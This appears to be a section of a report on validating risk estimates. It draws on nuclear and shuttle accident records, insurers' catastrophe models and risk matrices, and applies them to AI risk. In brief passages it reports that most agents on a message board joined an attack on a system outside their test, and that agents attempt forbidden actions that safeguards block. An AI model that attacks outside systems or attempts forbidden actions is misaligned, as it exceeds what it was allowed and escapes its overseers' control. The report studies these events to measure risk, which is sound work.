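Outcomes are easier to group than causes. Sienicki and Sienicki sort the worst results of AI into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human power, each of which could have many causes. These groups can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. Sorting catastrophes by the number of deaths would put each one in exactly one group. But the mildest group would then include a future in which humanity permanently loses power and nobody dies.

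The coding agent example shows how useful a complete set of outcomes can be. Data is permanently lost only when it disappears from the live system and no usable copy remains. This description covers the lost archive, although nobody had thought of its cause. Keeping a copy that nothing can erase for a year protects the company against the archive problem and many other causes that are not in the tree.

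After grouping outcomes, analysts still have to estimate how likely each group is. The company can use its records of how often it has to restore data, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count. Analysts therefore have to either add up the probabilities of the causes they know, with an allowance for the rest, or ask experts to estimate the probability of extinction directly.

Even the available data may come from the wrong conditions. Before July 2026, an analyst could easily have listed the outcome "an agent attacks a system outside its test", which would have covered the break-in exactly. But a probability measured on agents working alone would have been much too low. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

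## Checking past estimates against real accidents

The break-in at Hugging Face was one surprise, which is too little evidence to judge how far off risk estimates usually are. Nuclear power and spaceflight have longer records. Engineers and managers in both fields estimated the probability of disasters decades ago, and enough reactors have run and shuttles have flown since then to check some of those estimates.

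### Expected and observed counts

To test an estimate, multiply the estimated rate by the amount of operating experience. This gives the expected number of accidents, μ. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *n* of them:

P(*n*) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) / *n*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* (0! is 1).

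Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, mentions Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They did so twice in 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the expected number would have been 0.0052 and the chance of two or more events about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly far too low.

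An accident-free record is much weaker evidence. Indian officials called their reactors' safety record "impeccable" after about 335 reactor-years without a major accident. Raju points out that even if the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, India would have had a good chance of reaching 394 reactor-years without one. By the formula, that chance is 67%.

### Core melts

WASH-1400 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so the expected number of melts was 0.76. The verdict on the estimate depends on which accidents and which reactors we count:

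| What we count | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 0.76 | 3 | 4% |
| The reactors that melted in those accidents | 0.76 | 5 | 0.1% |
| All the events on Raju's list | 0.76 | 6 | 0.01% |
| All the reactors on Raju's list | 0.76 | 8 | 0.0001% |
| American reactors only, to the mid-2010s | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |

Raju's list adds three smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Raju prefers to count the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own years to the operating experience, which is reasonable for calculating an average rate. But the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so the rows that count events are a fairer test.

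The last row is closest to what WASH-1400 assessed, because Rasmussen's team studied American plants and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. Even for American plants, the result depends on when we stop counting. Three Mile Island melted after about 400 reactor-years, when the expected number of melts was only 0.02. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's estimate for a release of that kind, but a 2% chance of a melt by then does little to support the study's estimate for melts. By the mid-2010s American reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years, and one melt in that time is not especially surprising.

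People have also used reactor experience to argue that a risk estimate was not too low. In 1981, five years before the Chernobyl accident, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* compared the WASH-1400 study with the experience of American, foreign and US Navy reactors, and concluded that the study's core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation".

Three events in 15,247 reactor-years are compatible with any true rate between about one in 1,700 and one in 25,000 reactor-years. The WASH-1400 estimate is just inside the optimistic end of that range. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, conclude that the true risk when WASH-1400 appeared was four to ten times its estimate. The higher figure reflects the first 4,000 reactor-years, in which two of the three accidents happened.

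### Critics and the industry's reply

Raju mainly disputes the much lower estimates that manufacturers gave for newer designs. The French company Areva claimed one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse claimed one in 2 million for its AP1000. Raju starts with no preference among possible accident rates, then updates on the historical record. Even with Fukushima counted as one event, this gives a probability below one in 100,000 trillion that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure.

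That calculation applies the record of old reactors to new ones. Raju therefore also lets safety improve steadily with experience, by up to a factor of 50, and still gets a probability of only about one in 100 billion. But this result depends heavily on the limit of 50. With six events on record, a fiftyfold improvement would leave today's rate at about one in 32,000, still 44 times Areva's figure, so the assumption nearly ruled out the manufacturer's claim before any data were considered. Raju shows convincingly that past reactors were nowhere near this safe, but the new designs have too little operating experience to tell whether they are.

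Raju also asks why manufacturers resisted liability for accidents in India if they believed their own estimates. At the one-in-10-million accident probability claimed for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, insuring against the maximum liability under Indian law would cost about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor. Manufacturers may have feared unpredictable courts or a change in the law, so their resistance is weak evidence of how likely they thought an accident was.

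Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents. They warned that more than one melt could happen within a decade. At their estimated rate, 388 running reactors would average about one melt in ten years, with a 35% chance of none, so a decade without a melt would be only weak evidence against the estimate.

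Because there have been too few meltdowns to study alone, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette collected 216 nuclear events of all sizes for *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) and measured each by its cost. They found evidence of learning, since events costing more than $20 million became much rarer after Chernobyl. However, they still estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. An earlier version with 174 events, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), had estimated the same chance within 50 years. These estimates are unstable because Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the damage in the data. The data also include uranium mills and reprocessing plants, so they are not a direct test of core-melt estimates.

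The estimated chance of an accident also depends on the severity threshold. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) found a 14% chance of an accident at the top level of the international scale somewhere in the world within five years, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above.

PRA specialists reply that critics ignore the limited scope of most assessments. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the specialists say many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only accidents that begin inside the plant, so their totals should be lower than the real accident rate. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone who was told the number was the total risk. It also doesn't apply to the EPR and AP1000 estimates, which included external hazards such as floods and earthquakes.

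Others in the industry argue that operators fix each weakness after an accident, so old accidents are weak evidence about today's plants. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers have the same problem with every client who learns from experience, yet still find stable patterns in losses.

### Why the reactors melted

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the totals. WASH-1400 had pointed to small leaks and operator error before Three Mile Island. But Benjamin and colleagues attribute the core melting there mainly to poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which WASH-1400 had left out of its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover.

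Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. On this view, known risks have produced one melt in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the WASH-1400 figure, and risks that analysts left out or underrated caused the other melts. This explanation rests on a single accident, and Benjamin and colleagues admit that some people would say analysts underrated the Fukushima risk too.

The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. A competent analyst would not assume independence during a flood, because one wave can disable many generators. If a wave high enough to swamp them came once in 1,000 years, the annual chance of losing them together would be about one in 1,000, and adding more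 generators in the same place would not change it. Fault trees can easily represent this shared cause, but it is hard to estimate how often such a wave comes.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

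The managers could have consulted the record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121, or about 1 in 24, had failed. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

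Later estimates were much closer to the engineers'. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a study for NASA just after Challenger put the risk at 1 in 78. A limited-scope PRA in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

| Estimate per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
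|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1998 PRA, 1 in 234 | 0.58 | 11% |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Study after Challenger, 1 in 78 | 1.73 | 52% |

Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant loss rate from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 560, so they rule out the managers' figure but don't show which of the other estimates is most accurate.

In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated a 1 in 85 chance of losing the Shuttle on each flight, with a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They say this agrees well with the flight history, which was then two losses in 129 flights. But they built the model after both accidents and included what NASA had learned from them, so the agreement does not show that PRA could have predicted the losses.

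The risk also changed over time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the later model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. According to press coverage quoted by collectSPACE, the results were 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. If those figures are right, even the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of ten. Those rates imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights. Only one occurred, but the chance of one or fewer was about 25%.

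Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during those 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. It fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, which unexpectedly caused more debris to strike the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed PRA just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk at only a fifth of its true level and missed most of the danger from the two problems that destroyed Challenger and Columbia.

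### Learning from near misses

Accidents are too rare to correct an estimate quickly, but near misses are more common. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for events that could have led to core damage. Analysts model the event at the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event that left a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage is far more serious than one that left a 1 in a million chance, even if neither harmed anybody.

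The same method would work for the coding agent. The event tree assumes a 1% chance that staff can't restore data the agent deletes, and it predicts about 100 restorations a year across 1,000 companies. If the companies report 300, the estimate for permanent losses rises from 0.001 to 0.003 per company per year, without anyone having to wait for a permanent loss. The 1% is still an assumption, and attempts to restore data test it only if some of them fail.

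Without a method like this, people can easily take a near miss as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger's. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all and that nobody understood why the damage varied. A bridge that cracks under its normal load has no safety factor, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through a beam. Paté-Cornell describes the same mistake in the events leading up to BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew had several near misses and hoped the well would hold because it had held so far.

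Near misses are most useful when operators report them consistently. Wheatley and colleagues note that French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which the industry classes 600 to 800 as significant for safety, but few appear in the international database. Even a complete list of events may not reveal that several failures could share a cause. For example, the Fukushima generators could have passed every routine test without anyone learning that one wave would flood nearly all of them.

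### What PRA has been good for

PRA has a mixed record of estimating absolute probabilities. The best studies of reactors and shuttles seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of three to ten, which is poor for setting an insurance premium but far better than the shuttle managers' guess. The error tends to be larger for unfamiliar technology. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket.

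PRA has done better at ranking weaknesses that analysts already understood. WASH-1400 was right about the importance of small leaks and human error. In the shuttle model, debris during ascent fell from the largest risk to the third largest because the foam had improved and crews could inspect and repair the shuttle in orbit. But a ranking made before the Columbia accident would probably have put debris much lower.

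The strongest case for PRA is that it finds design flaws, because engineers can confirm a flaw without waiting for an accident. If a fault tree shows that two pumps depend on one cable, they can inspect the cable. It is harder to show how many accidents finding these flaws has prevented. Miller and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in modelled core damage frequency, but that figure comes from the plants' own PRAs, so it can't be used to check whether those PRAs are accurate. Costly accidents have also become rarer, but plants introduced better simulators and emergency instructions over the same period.

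### Checks for AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues list validation among the open questions for AI risk models. Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen would settle little. At the median estimates in Righetti's bioterrorism model, the probability of a decade without an epidemic is 98.5% if AI doesn't help attackers and 90% if it does, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that AI isn't helping them.

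Cybercrime is common enough that model estimates can be compared directly with past losses. With the most likely inputs, SaferAI's ransomware model implies 128 successful attacks a year without AI and 284 with the AI of late 2025. The yearly count would rarely vary by more than about 30 through chance, so one year of complete records could distinguish the two. But real records are incomplete. If only half of the victims reported an attack, 284 attacks would appear as 142, close to the figure without AI. Researchers could also test the method on an earlier year, using only information available when that year began. Simulated experts would be unsuitable for this test if their training data included that year's results.

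Researchers can also check forecasts of intermediate steps. Some AI capabilities have already arrived earlier than expert panels forecast. Researchers could test estimated success rates in the same way. For the fourth puzzle in SaferAI's malware study, the two groups' estimates imply 29 and about 17 successes in 50 realistic attacks, so a trial of that size would probably show which group was closer. It would not test the rest of the model, including whether the steps' probabilities can be multiplied as the model assumes.

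For loss of control, near-miss counts are the most promising evidence, because agents already attempt forbidden actions and safeguards already block some of them. If a model predicts 20 such attempts in every 10,000 runs, a company can easily check that against its logs. The company would have to define an attempt beforehand and keep its monitoring constant. Otherwise, the count could rise just because the company was looking harder. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that small nuclear events began to make up a larger share of the record after Three Mile Island partly because operators reported more of them.

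## What insurers' catastrophe models offer

Insurers also have to quantify the risk of disasters too rare to estimate from past cases alone. Since the late 1980s they have done this with catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of possible disasters and calculate what each would cost. The method could suit AI risk, because a failure in one widely used AI model might harm many companies at once.

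### From a storm to a loss

The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of American state insurance regulators, divides a catastrophe model into four parts. The hazard module is a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly frequency and an intensity, such as a hurricane's wind speed, at every place it reaches. The vulnerability module estimates how much damage a given type of building would suffer at a given intensity. The exposure module lists the insured buildings and their values, and the financial module applies the terms of each policy.

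Suppose a simulated hurricane brings winds of 130 miles an hour to a street where an old wooden house is insured for $400,000. If such a house would lose 30% of its value, the damage is $120,000. The owner pays the first $8,000 and the insurer pays the other $112,000. The model repeats this for every insured building in the storm's path and adds up the results. For an invented insurer with a catalogue of only five events, it might produce this table:

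| Event | Yearly frequency | Insurer's loss | Frequency × loss | Yearly frequency of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hurricane hits the city | 0.002 | $5 billion | $10 million | 0.002 |
| Severe hurricane hits the nearby coast | 0.008 | $2 billion | $16 million | 0.010 |
| Moderate hurricane hits the city | 0.02 | $800 million | $16 million | 0.030 |
| Moderate hurricane hits the nearby coast | 0.05 | $200 million | $10 million | 0.080 |
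| Tropical storm | 0.2 | $20 million | $4 million | 0.280 |

The fourth column adds up to an average yearly loss of $56 million, which the insurer's premiums have to cover. The last column gives the exceedance curve, which reaches 0.01 at $2 billion, so the insurer should expect a loss of at least that size once in 100 years on average. Such a loss has about a 10% chance in any ten years, and it could happen two years in a row. The insurer therefore needs access to $2 billion, either from its own capital or from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies.

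### Hurricane Andrew

Before 1992 most insurers estimated hurricane losses from past claims. Florida had seen few hurricanes for about 20 years, while the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast had risen by 75%, so the claims came from a quiet period on a much less populated coast. According to Insurance & Technology, insurers had come to believe a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion.

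Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. Within hours, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, according to Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for the firm. Insurers were sceptical, but the final figure was $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers failed, or twelve according to Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997), and State Farm's home insurance company survived only because its parent rescued it. AIR's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes that would cost more than $40 billion. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, AIR's founder, Clark (1992), warned that Andrew "was not a rare event" and that insurers should expect multibillion-dollar hurricanes every few years.

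AIR made its estimate after the storm had come ashore, so it tested the firm's figures for buildings and damage but not for how often such storms happen. Insurers adopted the models anyway, and later storms exposed gaps in them. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024) explains that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 caused more losses through flooding than through wind, which had been the usual source of hurricane losses. Katrina also drew attention to demand surge, the rise in building costs when thousands of owners need repairs at once. Modellers added these effects afterwards. Churney and Ma note that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, and they partly credit the models.

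### When one supplier fails everywhere

In the late nineteenth century, fire insurers stuck pins in maps to avoid covering too many buildings that a single fire could destroy. Insurers now call this accumulation analysis. It is harder for cyberattacks because one attack can reach a software company's customers in every country, so insurers have to track which policyholders share suppliers instead of where they are located.

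Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use the coding agent, and each has a 0.001 chance per year of a $20 million loss. The insurer's average yearly loss is $20 million. If the companies' losses are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss is $80 million, because the chance of more than four losses in a year is below 0.5%. If all the risk comes instead from a faulty update that hits 200 companies together once in 200 years, the average is still $20 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is $4 billion.

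A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows machines in July 2024. *Behind the Firewall* (2025), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reports that companies restored 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours. Many policies pay only for longer interruptions, which limited the claims. The study also found that the leading cyber models did little to represent such accidents, as opposed to attacks.

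Modellers have published many scenarios involving shared suppliers. In a study summarised in Insurance Journal's *When Billion Dollar Cyber Losses Strike* (2019), Guy Carpenter and the modelling firm CyberCube estimated losses of $14.3 billion for a long outage at a major cloud provider and $19 billion for data theft from a large email provider.

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a much larger scenario, in which a cyberattack disrupts a major financial payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated that world output over five years would fall short of its expected path by $2.2 trillion in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the worst, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Global cyber insurance premiums were then about $9 billion a year, so insurers could have covered only a tiny part of the loss.

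Weighting each version's loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $140 billion, but the announcement is unclear about the period. It gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance over five years. The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, or $140 billion a year if they are annual.

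For its 2025 study, Guy Carpenter ran three leading commercial models on the same portfolios of policies, scaled up to represent the whole cyber insurance market:

| Model | Insured loss once in 50 years | Insured loss once in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

A cyber loss of about $24 billion happens roughly once in 50 years in CyberCube's model and once in 200 years in Cyence's. Guy Carpenter attributes the difference mainly to how many companies each model assumes one event would hit, and less to how often each assumes events happen. The modellers have no catastrophic cyber claims to check their results against, so they rely heavily on expert judgement. Their results are closest for data theft, which has many precedents, and differ more for cloud outages,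 which have fewer, though still more than most AI catastrophes.

### How much cybercrime costs now

Ordinary cybercrime is common, but its total cost is also very uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, published in March 2026, reviewed 27 estimates that ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Security companies may have inflated some of them for commercial reasons. GovAI's own estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world:

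| Cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | $200 billion |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | $200 billion |
| Additional spending on defence | $100 billion |
| Total | $500 billion |

The 90% interval for damage from cybercrime is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some AI companies treat $100 billion of damage as a threshold for stronger safeguards. A 20% rise in cybercrime would add that much at the central estimate, but the rise needed ranges from 10% at the top of the interval to 100% at the bottom.

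GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly show a gradual rise in costs due to AI. Repeating the same survey every year would help, because a constant error in the total would not hide a trend, but the surveys would not show how much of any rise was due to AI. The total can also mislead because it includes defence spending, even when that spending prevents crimes.

### A blackout with no precedent

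GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe, considers an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. It would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, or 700 million person-days. The most disruptive recorded cyberattack on a grid caused about one ten-thousandth of that, or roughly 70,000 person-days without power.

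Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or trigger a spreading blackout and keep the power from coming back. The study found no single technical obstacle that AI might remove. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation appears to deter them in peacetime.

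A catastrophe model could help estimate the consequences of such an attack, because analysts can work out who would lose power and what each day would cost. Even these estimates are uncertain. In an older Lloyd's scenario, described in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, a similar number of people lose power (93 million), but the estimated damage ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Frequency is harder to estimate, because past attacks are far too small to extrapolate from and future ones depend on what attackers choose to do.

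GovAI advises against making the $100 billion attack the threshold for costly safeguards designed for that scenario. An AI that let less skilled attackers carry it out would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. A $10 billion attack looks much easier to carry out and may be a more useful threshold.

### What insurers have done about AI

Many ordinary liability policies may already cover harm from AI because they do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and some are trying to remove it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI applies to any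 system trained on data that can "create content or responses", including code, so a coding agent would clearly qualify.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a still broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in exclusions, but in July nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) likewise describes a split market with no clear standard. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that the head of Marsh, an insurance broker, had warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it available.

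The exclusions are weak evidence that AI is very dangerous. An insurer can exclude a risk without estimating it, and may do so because it has no claims history to base a price on. A Verisk executive told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all. The start-up Testudo, which S&P Global profiled, sees an opportunity and wants to insure companies against AI claims.

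Insurers have also begun to list possible AI losses. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* describes a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, nearly all of them underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. Respondents saw the greatest potential impact in professional indemnity insurance, which covers bad advice and other professional errors. Such a survey can rank scenarios, but a catastrophe model also needs a yearly frequency for each one.

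Lawsuits are starting to create a claims history for AI. Most concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so they will help insurers price those claims but will be of little use for estimating the risk of an AI-aided epidemic or a loss of control.

### Making insurers price a catastrophe

A financial stake improves risk estimates mainly when losses happen often enough to expose the bad ones. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which should make them more careful than a researcher whose forecast nobody will check. They had this incentive before Hurricane Andrew and still thought losses could not exceed $7 billion.

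An insurer also cannot lose more than it has. Suppose governments required AI developers to buy liability insurance, and one developer had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital could pay only 1% of the claims, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to work out whether the damage would be $1 trillion or $10 trillion. After human extinction or the collapse of the state, nobody could make it pay anything. Compulsory insurance could still be useful for smaller disasters, especially if insurers inspected developers and charged careless ones more.

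The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, offers a partial solution. It requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a limit. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to care about one another's safety. However, the public would still bear any losses above the limit, and a pool of a few AI companies might not hold much money.

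The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for uninsurable risks. Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. To make the developer bear the expected loss in advance, a court would have to award $100 billion after the minor accident. Few companies could pay that, and the court would need a credible estimate of the catastrophe's probability, because an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high.

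Governments could insure the largest losses themselves and charge AI developers a premium based on risk. They can raise more money than any insurer, but they may find it hard to charge enough. After Hurricane Andrew, Florida set up a public insurer for owners who could not find affordable cover elsewhere. By 2012 it was the largest property insurer in the state, and Churney and Ma thought its reserves would probably not cover a large storm, even though Florida had hurricane models for working out what the premiums should be.

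## Choosing numbers or ratings, and what regulators ask for

An insurer needs a number because it has to charge a premium. Most other organisations can choose how to describe a risk, and many prefer words or colours to probabilities. Their choice affects which risks they deal with first and whether anyone can later show that they were wrong.

### One decision, four descriptions

The company with the coding agent was considering a backup service that costs $50,000 a year and would prevent almost all permanent data losses. Each loss would cost $20 million. An analyst could describe the risk to the manager in four ways:

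| Form | What the analyst reports | Does it settle the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A permanent loss is unlikely but would be serious | No, because the manager can't compare "unlikely" with $50,000 |
| Risk matrix | Low likelihood and high severity, so a medium risk | Only if the company has a rule for medium risks |
| Likelihood band | Between 0.001 and 0.01 losses a year, or $20,000 to $200,000 | No, but it would if the service cost $10,000 or $500,000 |
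| Full distribution | A mean of $40,000 a year if the errors in the three failure rates are independent, or $148,000 if they rise and fall together | It depends on whether the errors share a cause |

Even the full distribution doesn't settle the matter, but it tells the manager what to find out next. It also takes the most work.

### How a matrix can rank a smaller risk higher

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "reduce if possible" and red for unacceptable. The British government uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization recommends one to airlines. The company might use this one:

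| | Loss under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Between once in ten years and once a year | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Less than once in ten years | Green | Green | Green |

Suppose the agent leaks the customer database 0.08 times a year, at a cost of $9 million each time. The expected loss is $720,000 a year, and the cell is green. The agent also corrupts a batch of invoices 0.2 times a year, at a cost of $150,000 each time. That comes to $30,000 a year, and the cell is yellow. A manager who follows the colours will deal with the invoices first, although the expected annual loss from leaks is 24 times as large.

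Changing the colours would not solve the problem. Cox proved in 2008 that a matrix can satisfy three sensible rules only if its colours follow a particular pattern. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A small increase in likelihood and severity must not turn green straight into red. Risks of equal size should have the same colour, at least for red and green. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, the only pattern that satisfies them is the one above, and it still ranks the invoices above the leak.

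The reason is that the borders between cells run straight up or straight across, while a line joining risks of equal expected cost slopes down across the grid. A loss of $1 million once in ten years, for example, has the same expected cost as a loss of $100,000 once a year. Under the rules, a red risk is always larger than a green one, but a yellow risk can be smaller than a green one.

Risk matrices do worst when the likely harms are mild and the severe harms are rare. Cox's example uses a two-by-two grid. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. Its size, likelihood times severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium, but its size is only 0.09. In this example,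 every medium hazard is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the matrix.

This pattern is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a risk matrix on Canadian data on infections from blood transfusions, where the most dangerous infections were also the rarest. The matrix's colours ranked the 12 real infections correctly, although the risks coloured green differed in size by a factor of 1,000. It ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added four invented infections to fill a gap in the data. Two of these, with scores of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a common virus with a score of 10 on the same fitted curve was rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude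 that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

The scales can cause errors too. Under an American military standard, a fuel leak of 10 pounds once a week could be rated high, while a leak of one ounce five times an hour is rated medium. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that the second leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. Both leaks are in the top frequency category, so they count as equally frequent.

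Many organisations make risk matrices worse by choosing colours without any rule. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found inconsistently coloured matrices in most of the papers it examined, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Better design helps a little. Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version that the British government adopted in 2020, with cells that grow as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it to decide which of two risks was worse got 11 of 18 questions right, compared with the nine expected from guessing.

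Ratings also can't be added, so a matrix can't show whether ten yellow risks are together worse than one red risk or far less serious. A matrix can quickly sort a hundred hazards into those that need study and those that probably don't, but it is a poor way to divide a budget among them.

### The case against numbers

Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative models but warn that people tend to give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. The bow-tie model of June 2026 put the chance of losing control of AI at 12.8%, a figure given to one decimal place even though it was based on guesses that could each have been off by a factor of two.

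A developer can also choose a flattering number. Gasiola and colleagues show that a risk can look small or large depending on which event's probability the developer reports. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, the probability per conversation is 0.00001%, which sounds negligible. At that same rate, a developer whose system has two billion conversations a year should expect 200 serious harms a year.

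In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They write that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that nobody can give one for these estimates.

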